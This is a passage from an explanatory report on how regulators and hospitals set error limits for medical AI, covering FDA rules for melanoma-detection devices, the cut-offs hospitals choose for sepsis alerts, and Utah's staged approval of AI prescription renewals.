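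Another limitation is that the minimum applies to the device's output, but the doctor makes the decision. Nevisense by itself detected 96.6% of melanomas in its main trial. In a separate study, summarised by Innolitics, 41 dermatologists detected 77.2% without it and 83.6% with it. The studies used different lesions, but the gap suggests that doctors often overrule a correct warning. The requirement that doctors be more accurate with the device than without it partly addresses this, but it sets no minimum for their accuracy.

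Commenters made several other proposals that the FDA turned down:

- Some wanted to keep these devices in Class III because each needs its own kind of trial. The FDA replied that the special controls leave room for different trial designs.
- Some wanted the new type to include devices for general practitioners. The FDA's answer was that the device depends on a trained specialist choosing which lesions to test.
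- Some asked for factory inspections before sale and the annual reports that Class III devices require. The FDA considered both unnecessary for a product that varies little between batches and only assists a doctor.

In the Federal Register order, the FDA responded to panel members who thought the evidence too thin. It said that it had MelaFind's approval file, published studies and its own databases of incidents and recalls, and that the law lets it write special controls from data on a single device. The databases are the weakest part of this case. According to the FDA's 2022 briefing, a search found no valid incident reports for either device and one recall, of about 65 MelaFind units. The absence of reports proves little because so few devices were in use, and because a doctor who finds a melanoma two years after a negative reading may never connect the two.

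### Checking again after sale

The panel had wanted more evidence from real use before the FDA relaxed its rules. Instead, the FDA made it a condition of clearance that this evidence is collected once the device is on the market. A surveillance study must show that the device still meets the standards it met before sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier data are good enough. The study could also cover groups with few cases in the original trial, such as people with darker skin.

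Under the order's timetable, a manufacturer should generally submit its study plan within 30 days of clearance, and the FDA expects to approve it within 90. The first patient should join within six months of that approval, 20% of patients within 12 months, half within 24 and all of them within 36. A device could therefore be on sale for more than three years before its manufacturer finishes recruiting patients. These dates are expectations, not part of the regulation, and a manufacturer that misses one should generally send the FDA a status report every six months. The order does not specify what happens if the study finds that a device's sensitivity is 80%.

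Software changes can also cut short the studies that the FDA requires after approval. The FDA approved MelaFind in 2011 on condition that the company carry out such a study. The study ended early in 2016 because the company had changed the device's software and firmware, and the FDA accepted a study of doctors reading cases as support for the new version. Companies update AI software often, so this could easily happen again. The new rule does at least stop a manufacturer from quietly moving the cut-off between a positive and a negative result. The FDA would probably require a new 510(k) for that, unless it had approved a plan for the change in advance.

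### DermaSensor and the 1,074 false alarms

The rule covers only devices for doctors trained in skin cancer. DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in January 2024, is a separate device type for doctors who are not dermatologists, so the 90% minimum does not apply to it. The doctor places a handheld probe on a lesion that already looks suspicious. The probe shines light into the skin, and the software analyses the light that scatters back and displays either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". The result is meant to help the doctor decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist.

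Innolitics' *DermaSensor*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the main trial. Thirty primary care doctors in the United States and Australia scanned 1,579 suspicious lesions on 1,005 people, without seeing the device's results, and then biopsied every lesion. The biopsies found 224 high-risk lesions, of which 205 were cancers and 19 were severely abnormal moles that the trial grouped with melanoma. The device's sensitivity was 95.5% and its specificity was 20.7%. The table converts these percentages into numbers of lesions and adds rows for the doctors' own judgements (sensitivity 83.0%, specificity 54.2%) and for a policy of referring every lesion.

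| | Doctors alone | DermaSensor alone | Refer every lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk lesions flagged, of 224 | about 186 | 214 | 224 |
| High-risk lesions missed | about 38 | 10 | 0 |
| Benign lesions flagged, of 1,355 | about 621 | 1,074 | 1,355 |
| False alarms per high-risk lesion flagged | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The trial's two main criteria were that the device be more sensitive than the doctors and that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. The second criterion is very low. A device that flagged 95.5% of lesions at random would have a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 4.5%, which add up to exactly 100%. One commenter later suggested the same test for the 2026 rule, but the FDA left it out.

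A secondary goal was to beat 90% sensitivity, the FDA's estimate of how well dermatologists do. DermaSensor met it, with a confidence interval whose lower bound was 91.7%, but most of the lesions included in that result were basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas. The device found 24 of the 29 melanomas, or 82.8%, with an interval from 64.2% to 94.2%. When severely abnormal moles are included, it found 42 of 48 lesions, or 87.5%. Among people aged 40 and over, the only group for whom the FDA authorised the device, it found 37 of 41 of these lesions, or 90.2%, and one more miss would have put it below 90%. Under a rule like the one for dermatologists' devices, DermaSensor might therefore pass or fail depending on which lesions the FDA defined as dangerous and which patients it counted.

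### Are the false alarms worth it?

The FDA accepted the low specificity because a false negative carries a "significantly greater risk", particularly with melanoma, and because the doctor makes the final decision. A doctor who simply followed the device would find 28 more high-risk lesions than the doctors found alone, but would also raise 453 more false alarms, or about 16 for each extra lesion. By this rough measure, the trade-off is worthwhile if missing a high-risk lesion is at least 16 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

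But anyone who thinks a miss is far worse than that should not use the device either. Compared with referring every suspicious lesion, DermaSensor avoids 281 unnecessary referrals and misses ten high-risk lesions, or 28 referrals avoided per miss. Always following the device is therefore the best of the three policies only if a miss is between about 16 and 28 times as bad as a false alarm. Vickers and colleagues find a cut-off of 2 or 3% plausible for skin biopsies, which implies a ratio of 32 or more, so the clinic should refer every suspicious lesion. Even the lesions that the device marked "Monitor" in this trial had a 3.4% chance of being high-risk, which is above that cut-off. But many of the cancers a doctor might miss are basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and almost never spread, and this lowers the ratio.

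The device does more than prompt doctors to refer more lesions. The FDA estimated that doctors who referred enough lesions to catch 95.5% of the high-risk ones without the device would have had a specificity of only 9.0%, compared with the device's 20.7%. But the device's negative results are unreliable. In a test on 64 lesions, when one scan was negative, a second scan was also negative only 46% of the time.

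Doctors are supposed to combine the device's result with their own judgement, and three further studies tested this with photographs. In the first, 108 primary care doctors judged 25 malignant and 25 benign lesions, with and without the device's output. With the output, their sensitivity rose from 82.0% to 91.4%, and their specificity fell from 44.2% to 32.4%. For the mix of lesions in the main trial, this would mean about eight extra false alarms for each extra high-risk lesion detected, half as many as if doctors always followed the device. If only 5% of a clinic's suspicious lesions were malignant, the figure would be about 24 extra false alarms.

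Whether these doctors became more accurate depends on the measure. The FDA used the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a doctor rates a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. This area rose from 0.708 to 0.762. But the share of correct decisions fell slightly, from 63.1% to 61.9%, because the doctors gained less on the malignant lesions than they lost on the benign ones. The 2026 rule requires "superior accuracy" from doctors who use a device, but the measure was deliberately left unspecified, so a manufacturer with results like these could meet the requirement on one measure and fail it on another.

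The other two studies included more melanomas. With the device, doctors' sensitivity for melanoma rose from 68.8% to 75.4% in one and from 70.2% to 79.1% in the other. They still missed at least a fifth of the melanomas, though they were working only from photographs.

Critics of low specificity say it leads to unnecessary biopsies, anxiety and longer waiting lists. The biopsy objection is weaker for DermaSensor than for MelaFind, because a patient with a false alarm first sees a dermatologist, who may recognize that the lesion is harmless. The waiting list is a more serious problem. An FDA official told the panel that new patients may wait 30 days or more to see a dermatologist. If false alarms lengthen that wait, they delay treatment for people who do have melanoma, which is the harm that high sensitivity is supposed to prevent.

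Clinics could use the score from 1 to 10 that DermaSensor shows with each positive result to see the most urgent patients sooner. In the trial, 61% of lesions with a score of 10 were high-risk, compared with 6% of those scoring 1 to 3. But a second scan reproduced a score of 10 only 62.5% of the time, and scores from 1 to 8 less than 37.5% of the time.

None of the studies measured anxiety or waiting times. In the main trial, the doctors biopsied every lesion regardless of the device's output, so a false alarm could not change anyone's care. The panel had asked the FDA to weigh the psychological effects of false positives. In the 2026 order, the FDA counts these effects as part of the general risk of false results and does not require manufacturers to measure them.

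Doctors can also decline to use a device that raises too many false alarms. Dermatology Times' *AI Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* reports that MelaFind, which the FDA approved with a specificity of about 10%, left the market because it led to unnecessary biopsies and was of limited use in the clinic.

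## Sepsis alerts: how hospitals choose and recheck a warning threshold

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Software that looks for sepsis runs on every patient in a hospital, day and night, without a doctor having to start it. It turns each patient's records into a risk score, often every 15 minutes, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a cut-off. A vendor usually builds the model, but the hospital can choose the cut-off and so decide how much error to accept.

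### The 2021 test at Michigan

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

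At a cut-off score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of those involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Doctors had already started treating many of the septic patients it flagged. Only 183 of the flagged stays, or one in 38, involved a septic patient who had not received antibiotics in time.

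Epic had reported an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so the model could score well by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

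Epic replied that a higher cut-off would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two thirds of cases, would have missed even more.

Later tests of the same model gave mixed results, some much better than Michigan's. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window in two county emergency departments, and that half of the alerts for true cases came after sepsis had begun.

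### What the revised model improved

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 stays at four health systems. To compare the sites, they calculated the cutoff score that would find 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

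| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Non-septic patients flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Chance that a flagged patient has sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The original model did better here than in the 2021 test, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, but the new version outperformed it at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7 to 14% of the patients flagged by the original model had sepsis. The new version's results were also consistent with Epic's own figures this time (an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86).

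The row of scores shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, it would miss more than 40% of its sepsis cases, and probably many more. The scores are also not probabilities, so a hospital has to check what each one means for its own patients before it applies a cost ratio.

Wong, Currey and colleagues describe a setting with 60% sensitivity as highly sensitive, although it misses two cases in five. They followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so they left out patients who became septic in that time. If those patients count as misses, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to 42%. This is a harsh way to count. The study's definition of sepsis depends on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so doctors had probably already suspected it in many of these patients.

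In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own. Epic told TechTarget that most of those tests concerned first-generation models. That is true, but the results still matter for patients at hospitals that use those models.

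### Moving the cut-off

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area, has published enough detail to show the effect of changing the cut-off. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the new version of Epic's sepsis model at the group's nine hospitals from March to August 2024. The model scored 198,494 visits and stays, of which 5,832 (2.9%) involved sepsis. The table converts the paper's percentages into approximate numbers of patients, counting only each patient's first alert.

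| | Cut-off of 9 | Higher cut-off that finds 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Septic patients missed | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| False alarms | 37,200 | 14,000 |
| Patients flagged per true case | 8.7 | 5 |
| Patients flagged per day, all nine hospitals | 250 | 104 |

If alerts were spread evenly, an emergency nurse who takes on 15 new patients in a shift would get about three alerts at the lower cut-off and one at the higher.

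Raising the cut-off avoids about 18 false alarms for each extra case the software misses. On a simple comparison of harms, a hospital should therefore raise it only if a missed case is less than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Sepsis kills and a false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, which favors the lower cut-off, but doctors sometimes catch cases that the software misses. Each false alarm also does more harm when there are many others. A nurse who gets one a shift will probably check the patient, while a nurse who gets twenty may stop reading them and miss the true alerts too. The simple comparison treats every false alarm as equally harmful, so it understates the case for a higher cut-off on a busy ward.

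The cut-off of 9 came from the Youden index, a statistical rule that picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This rule implicitly weighs missed cases against false alarms, and the weighting depends on how common sepsis is. Mass General Brigham had 33 patients without sepsis for every patient with it, so one missed case lowers the sum as much as 33 false alarms do. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, so one missed case counts as much as only 9 false alarms. The rule gives a cut-off of 18 for this group, though presumably nobody at the hospital believes that missing sepsis is less serious in these patients.

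Repeated alerts make the burden heavier than the table shows, because a patient whose score stays high can trigger a new alert every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that develops within 12 hours, compared with 4 to 8 if an alert counts as right whenever sepsis follows later in the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap at a cut-off of 25, where 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis but only about 4% of individual alerts were right. A hospital can block repeat alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make any single alert more likely to be right.

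### Testing before anyone sees an alert

A careful hospital starts with its own past records. Mass General Brigham matched the model's inputs to its own data fields and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits and stays. At this step, a hospital must also decide how to define sepsis. Under the definition in the table, there were 5,832 cases, and 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis. Under the definition used for national surveillance, there were 3,881 cases, and 5.9% of flagged patients had sepsis. Under the one used for hospital quality reporting, the figures were 2,366 and 6.8%.

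The hospital then runs a silent trial, in which the software scores current patients but nobody sees the results. The published figures for Mass General Brigham come from this stage. The results are hidden because a doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and since those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, they can make the alert look more accurate than it is. The four health systems in the other study could not run a silent trial of both versions because they already relied on the old one for patient care. They switched their alerts to the new version and kept the old one running with its results hidden for comparison.

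Dutta and colleagues set two alternative targets in advance for choosing a cut-off, which were a sensitivity of at least 80% or at least a 15% chance that a flagged patient has sepsis. A cut-off of 9 meets only the sensitivity target, and the higher cut-off in the table meets only the other. Apparently no cut-off met both. They used the targets to choose a cut-off, not as a test the model could fail, and concluded that false alarms might limit the model's usefulness.

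If the hospital goes ahead, it can start with one department. The emergency department is the obvious choice because the model performed best there. Over an eight-hour horizon, its AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill and the scores separate patients less well.

After launch, the hospital has to watch for drift, a change in performance as patients or practices change. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of the silent trial and found no drift. But the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so if every patient's score rose by five points, the number of alerts would rise sharply and the AUC would stay the same.

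The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

Nurses' complaints prompted the pause. A hospital could instead set a written limit in advance, such as the maximum number of flagged patients staff may have to check for each true case. In a hospital group the size of Mass General Brigham, with about 1,750 patients flagged each week, the weekly share who have sepsis would normally stay within about 1.5 percentage points of 11.4%. A fall to 9% would show up within about a week, once doctors had determined which patients had sepsis.

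### A device that missed its pass mark

Continuous sepsis monitors such as Epic's long operated outside FDA oversight. The agency's first decision in this area, the FDA (2024) order for Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, covers only patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. The order sets no numerical performance goal, but it requires manufacturers of this type of device to justify their goals clinically, monitor performance in real use, and tell users how the device is currently performing.

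In April 2026 the FDA cleared the first continuous sepsis monitor, made by Bayesian Health, through the 510(k) route with ImmunoScore as the predicate. The device shows a single flag, "Sepsis Risk High", instead of a score. The company's summary, which the FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter, describes a test on 7,732 stays at four hospitals. To pass, the device needed a lower confidence bound for accuracy above 80% both in patients with sepsis and in patients without it.

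The device flagged 185 of 233 septic patients, or 79.4% (confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%), about 13 short of its target of about 198. It comfortably met its target for patients without sepsis, leaving 89.5% of them unflagged. The FDA cleared the device and it went on sale despite missing a target agreed in advance, a situation the IDx-DR documents did not cover. The company's summary bases the case for equivalence on the "totality of device performance", including the share of flags that were correct, which was 11.7%.

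The FDA does not explain in its letter why it accepted the shortfall. Bayesian Health argues in its summary that ImmunoScore is for patients already suspected of having sepsis, among whom the condition is more common than the 3% in its own test. That is a good reason to accept a low share of correct flags, but not to accept more missed cases than planned, since prevalence does not directly change sensitivity. The test also used a lenient timing rule, counting a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, whereas Wong, Currey and colleagues discarded late scores.

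*Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, a company press release carried by Health IT Outcomes, gives a sensitivity of 82% from a 2022 study and does not mention the 79.4%. It also reports that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts in time. Those patients may have differed in other ways from patients whose clinicians responded late. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, had approved an additional payment for the device.

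Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model reduces deaths. This before-and-after comparison found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. But it identified patients from billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which makes survival appear to improve.

### Guidance without a number

Hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, who cite a 2025 survey of US hospitals. To improve on this, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will tune or test it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own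 patients. After launch, it advises hospitals to test the tool regularly, keep a dashboard, and report errors to their leaders and the vendor. It also recommends checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones.

The guidance includes no acceptable error rate, testing interval or criteria for when a hospital should switch a tool off. CHAI followed it with more detailed playbooks in May 2026, and the Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification. A director at Mercy Health, quoted by 24x7, praised the playbooks for letting each organisation keep its own "risk tolerance".

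A single national figure would be hard to defend, because the guidance covers everything from scheduling software to diagnosis, and even one sepsis model performed very differently at four health systems. That is a reason for hospitals to choose different limits, but the guidance could still have recommended that each hospital write down its limit before launch.

### Can a small hospital do this?

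One objection is that only large academic centres have the staff and patients for such tests, and Mass General Brigham's figures support it. Its two smallest hospitals, both in a federal category for remote rural sites, together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. A hospital whose model detected 41 of 50 cases would measure a sensitivity of 82%, with a confidence interval from about 69% to 90%. With so few cases, the hospital could hardly tell a good model from a mediocre one, and it would need years to notice a gradual decline in performance.

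The Joint Commission and CHAI reply that hospitals can scale monitoring to their circumstances, use their existing safety committees and get help from vendors. Pennic (2026) reports in *Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) Launches In-Depth Governance Playbooks* that the new playbooks are also meant to work for community clinics with few resources. Vendor help is the most practical of these suggestions but also the least independent, as the history of Epic's first model shows. Small hospitals can also pool their cases, as the two rural hospitals did when they joined a larger group's trial.

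The model may perform adequately in such places. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the original version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, so it may be most useful where patients are less ill. At Mass General Brigham's rural hospitals, the new version ranked patients about as well as at the academic ones. But fewer than 1% of the rural patients had sepsis, so a larger share of alerts would be false at any given sensitivity. A small hospital can check this without a statistician by counting its alerts each week and asking the nurses how many were worth the interruption.

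## Prescription renewals in Utah: autonomy granted in stages

Utah has written down an error limit before launch for some AI systems that renew prescriptions, which the national guidance for hospitals did not ask anyone to do. At first, a physician checks every decision such a system makes, and the system must agree with physicians at a stated rate before it may act alone. The state's first and best-known agreement, with a company called Doctronic, includes these stages but does not state a required rate. Almost all the published results come from that pilot.

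### What the state waives

The Utah legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, inside the state's Department of Commerce. A company whose product would break a state rule can ask the office to set the rule aside for up to 12 months while both sides collect evidence. The agency that regulates the field, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, also has to sign. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, a health company submits a short proposal, then a long one for outside clinicians and engineers to review, and then a working version of the product that the office can try to break.

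Prescribing normally requires a licence, so the main concession is the Division's promise not to act against software that renews prescriptions within the agreed terms. Patients can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But under the office's contract with Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division will not discipline physicians for unprofessional conduct if their only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber.

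### Legion Health's two gates

A later agreement, with the psychiatry clinic Legion Health, has the clearest numbers. The clinic's software renews maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety. A summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives these stages:

| Stage | Physician review | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Every case, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | More than 98% |
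| Next 1,000 requests | Every case, afterwards | More than 99% |
| After that | A random sample each month | No further gate |

The software may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics. It must hand the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

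The second threshold is higher than the first, presumably because mistakes can now reach patients. A physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy during the first 250 requests, but during the next 1,000, a patient may have taken the pills for days before anyone reviews the case.

A company that misses a gate stays at its current stage, whereas Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor went on sale after missing its target. If Legion misses its first gate, physicians keep checking every renewal in advance, which costs the company money but protects patients. But if it misses the second, the software would apparently keep sending renewals that physicians see only afterwards, unless the office stepped in. The office can end any agreement at any time, and for its newest pilots it has added a rule that a severe adverse event automatically returns the system to full physician review.

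### What five disagreements in 250 prove

Five disagreements in 250 requests make an agreement rate of exactly 98%, which is not "more than 98%", so Legion can afford only four. But even a system that passes may be a good deal worse than its score. If physicians truly disagree with a share p of the system's decisions, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing five or fewer disagreements is:

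P(X ≤ 5) = Σ C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k), for k from 0 to 5

If the true disagreement rate were about 4.2%, or one renewal in 24, the chance of five or fewer disagreements in the first 250 requests would be 5%. Five disagreements are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 4.2%, roughly twice the observed 2%. With four disagreements, the upper bound is 3.6%. To show with the same confidence that the true rate was below 2%, Legion could have at most one disagreement in the 250 requests.

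A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first gate about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 98.5% would fail about one time in three. The second gate allows nine disagreements in 1,000, for a confidence bound of about 1.6% on the disagreement rate, and a 97% system would almost certainly fail it. But if nobody had ended the stage early, about 30 disputed renewals would have gone out by then.

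Monthly sampling is even worse at finding rare errors. If 5 of 1,000 renewals in a month are dangerous and physicians review a random 10%, they have about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of reviewing none of the five.

### Doctronic: 250 of what?

Utah announced the Doctronic pilot in January 2026. It covers about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants and blood thinners. Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The software looks up their prescriptions in a national database and then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

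Accounts of the pilot differ on when physicians stop checking renewals in advance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by the Stanford professor Michelle Mello, puts the limit at the first 250 patients, while others put it at 250 for each class of drug. The signed contract supports Mello's account. It required physicians to review renewals in advance for the first 250 patients in total, review those for the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

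The office later changed the rule, so the other version is now more accurate. According to the office's FAQ, each group of medications moves to the second phase separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

This is an improvement because, under the old rule, most of the 250 patients could have been on statins and blood pressure pills and only a handful on blood thinners, and physicians would still have stopped checking all these drugs in advance at the same time. The contract lists drugs in at least nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves to the next stage.

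### The first five months

In May the state published results for the pilot's first five months, all from the phase in which physicians checked every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
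| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a physician** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Physician thought the AI overcautious | 87 |

These results contain at least three agreement rates. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. If the cases the AI passed on also count as decisions, the first physician agreed with about 85% of its decisions. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, quoted the 97% and called the results "very reasonable".

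The 97% agreement rate deserves the least weight, because Doctronic sent a case to a second physician only when the first had objected. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. The second physician overruled the first in about two thirds of these cases. If physicians differ that much, a second physician would probably have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted.

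In its proposal to the state, Doctronic had cited a higher figure, reporting that its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. Its own staff had produced that figure in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and the top diagnosis matched in only 81% of the consultations. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone on a long-term drug needs a blood test before a renewal, so the fall from 99% to 91% does not show that the software got worse. But the state did let the pilot start without evidence on renewals, a decision that Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, criticizes in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

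No numerical threshold applied to any of these figures. Doctronic's contract lists "physician concordance rate" among its benchmarks but does not specify the required rate. Under Legion's rule, Doctronic would have failed at either 91% or 97%.

Legion's rule may not be the better one, however. The State of Utah reported in *Healthcare AI*, slides for its medical board, that physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree on only nine renewals in ten, a system can hardly exceed 98% agreement unless it sticks to easy cases or its reviewers defer to it. The office now expects companies to publish the AI's disagreement rate beside a measured rate for pairs of humans. That is a fairer standard than a round number, though a system could meet it and still make more dangerous mistakes than a physician.

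### Why agreement is not safety

The reviewing physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney problem, or is never asked about one, the AI and the physician can make the same mistake, and the case counts as agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) examined this weakness in a May memorandum. The database that Doctronic consults shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking an antidepressant. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or arrange a free video appointment, but it recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of these and that it record the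 reasons of those who refuse.

The office mainly argued that ordinary renewals often involve no more information than those in the pilot. Clinicians covering for a colleague approve batches of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. A strict information requirement would also exclude some people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults. But the office conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, the kind of illness this pilot covers.

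The office's claim that full records would add little safety is less convincing. It reasoned that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but a few pages later it proposed that Doctronic should have current laboratory results on file before renewing certain blood thinners, and a blood test on file within 30 days of a patient's first refill of the diuretic chlorthalidone.

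An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. A physician who wants a routine cholesterol test before renewing a statin counts as much as one who notices internal bleeding in a patient on a blood thinner. Doctronic has rated its disagreements for risk. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that none of the reported cases went beyond "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is somewhat reassuring, but 250 patients without a serious incident would still be compatible with a true incident rate of 1.2%, and at this stage physicians were still stopping the renewals they objected to.

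Withholding a drug can also do harm. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. If the software is too cautious, some patients may give up before they reach a physician, and they would not be counted in a measure of agreement on approved renewals. At the time of its status note, the office had no robust evidence of the pilot's benefits because it had left measuring most of them to later phases.

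### Reviewers on the company's payroll

The physicians who produced these agreement rates work for Doctronic. The company's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* describes each reviewer as "one of our physicians". A high agreement rate helps their employer win the right to operate without their review, and every objection delays that. They also know what the AI recommended before they give their own opinion, which may make them more likely to agree.

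There is no evidence that the reviewers were lenient, and a group trying to please the company would be unlikely to have objected to 9% of its renewals. The pressure may have more effect on how Doctronic uses the results. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after reviewers found it overcautious. The office says its agreements give companies no incentive to pass fewer cases to humans. That is hard to believe, since each automatic renewal saves a physician's time.

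The state has started an independent review of the data. The review would be most useful if outside physicians assessed a random sample of cases, including those on which everyone agreed, with the patients' full records but without the AI's recommendation. Jan Carney and Mary Tipton of the American College of Physicians want roughly this kind of evidence. They wrote to the chair of the state's medical board, urging the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "independently validated evidence" of safety.

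### Who may set the tolerance?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members wrote to the office and asked it to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision that requires reassessing the dose, side effects and possible drug interactions. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told reporters that his patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. He gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

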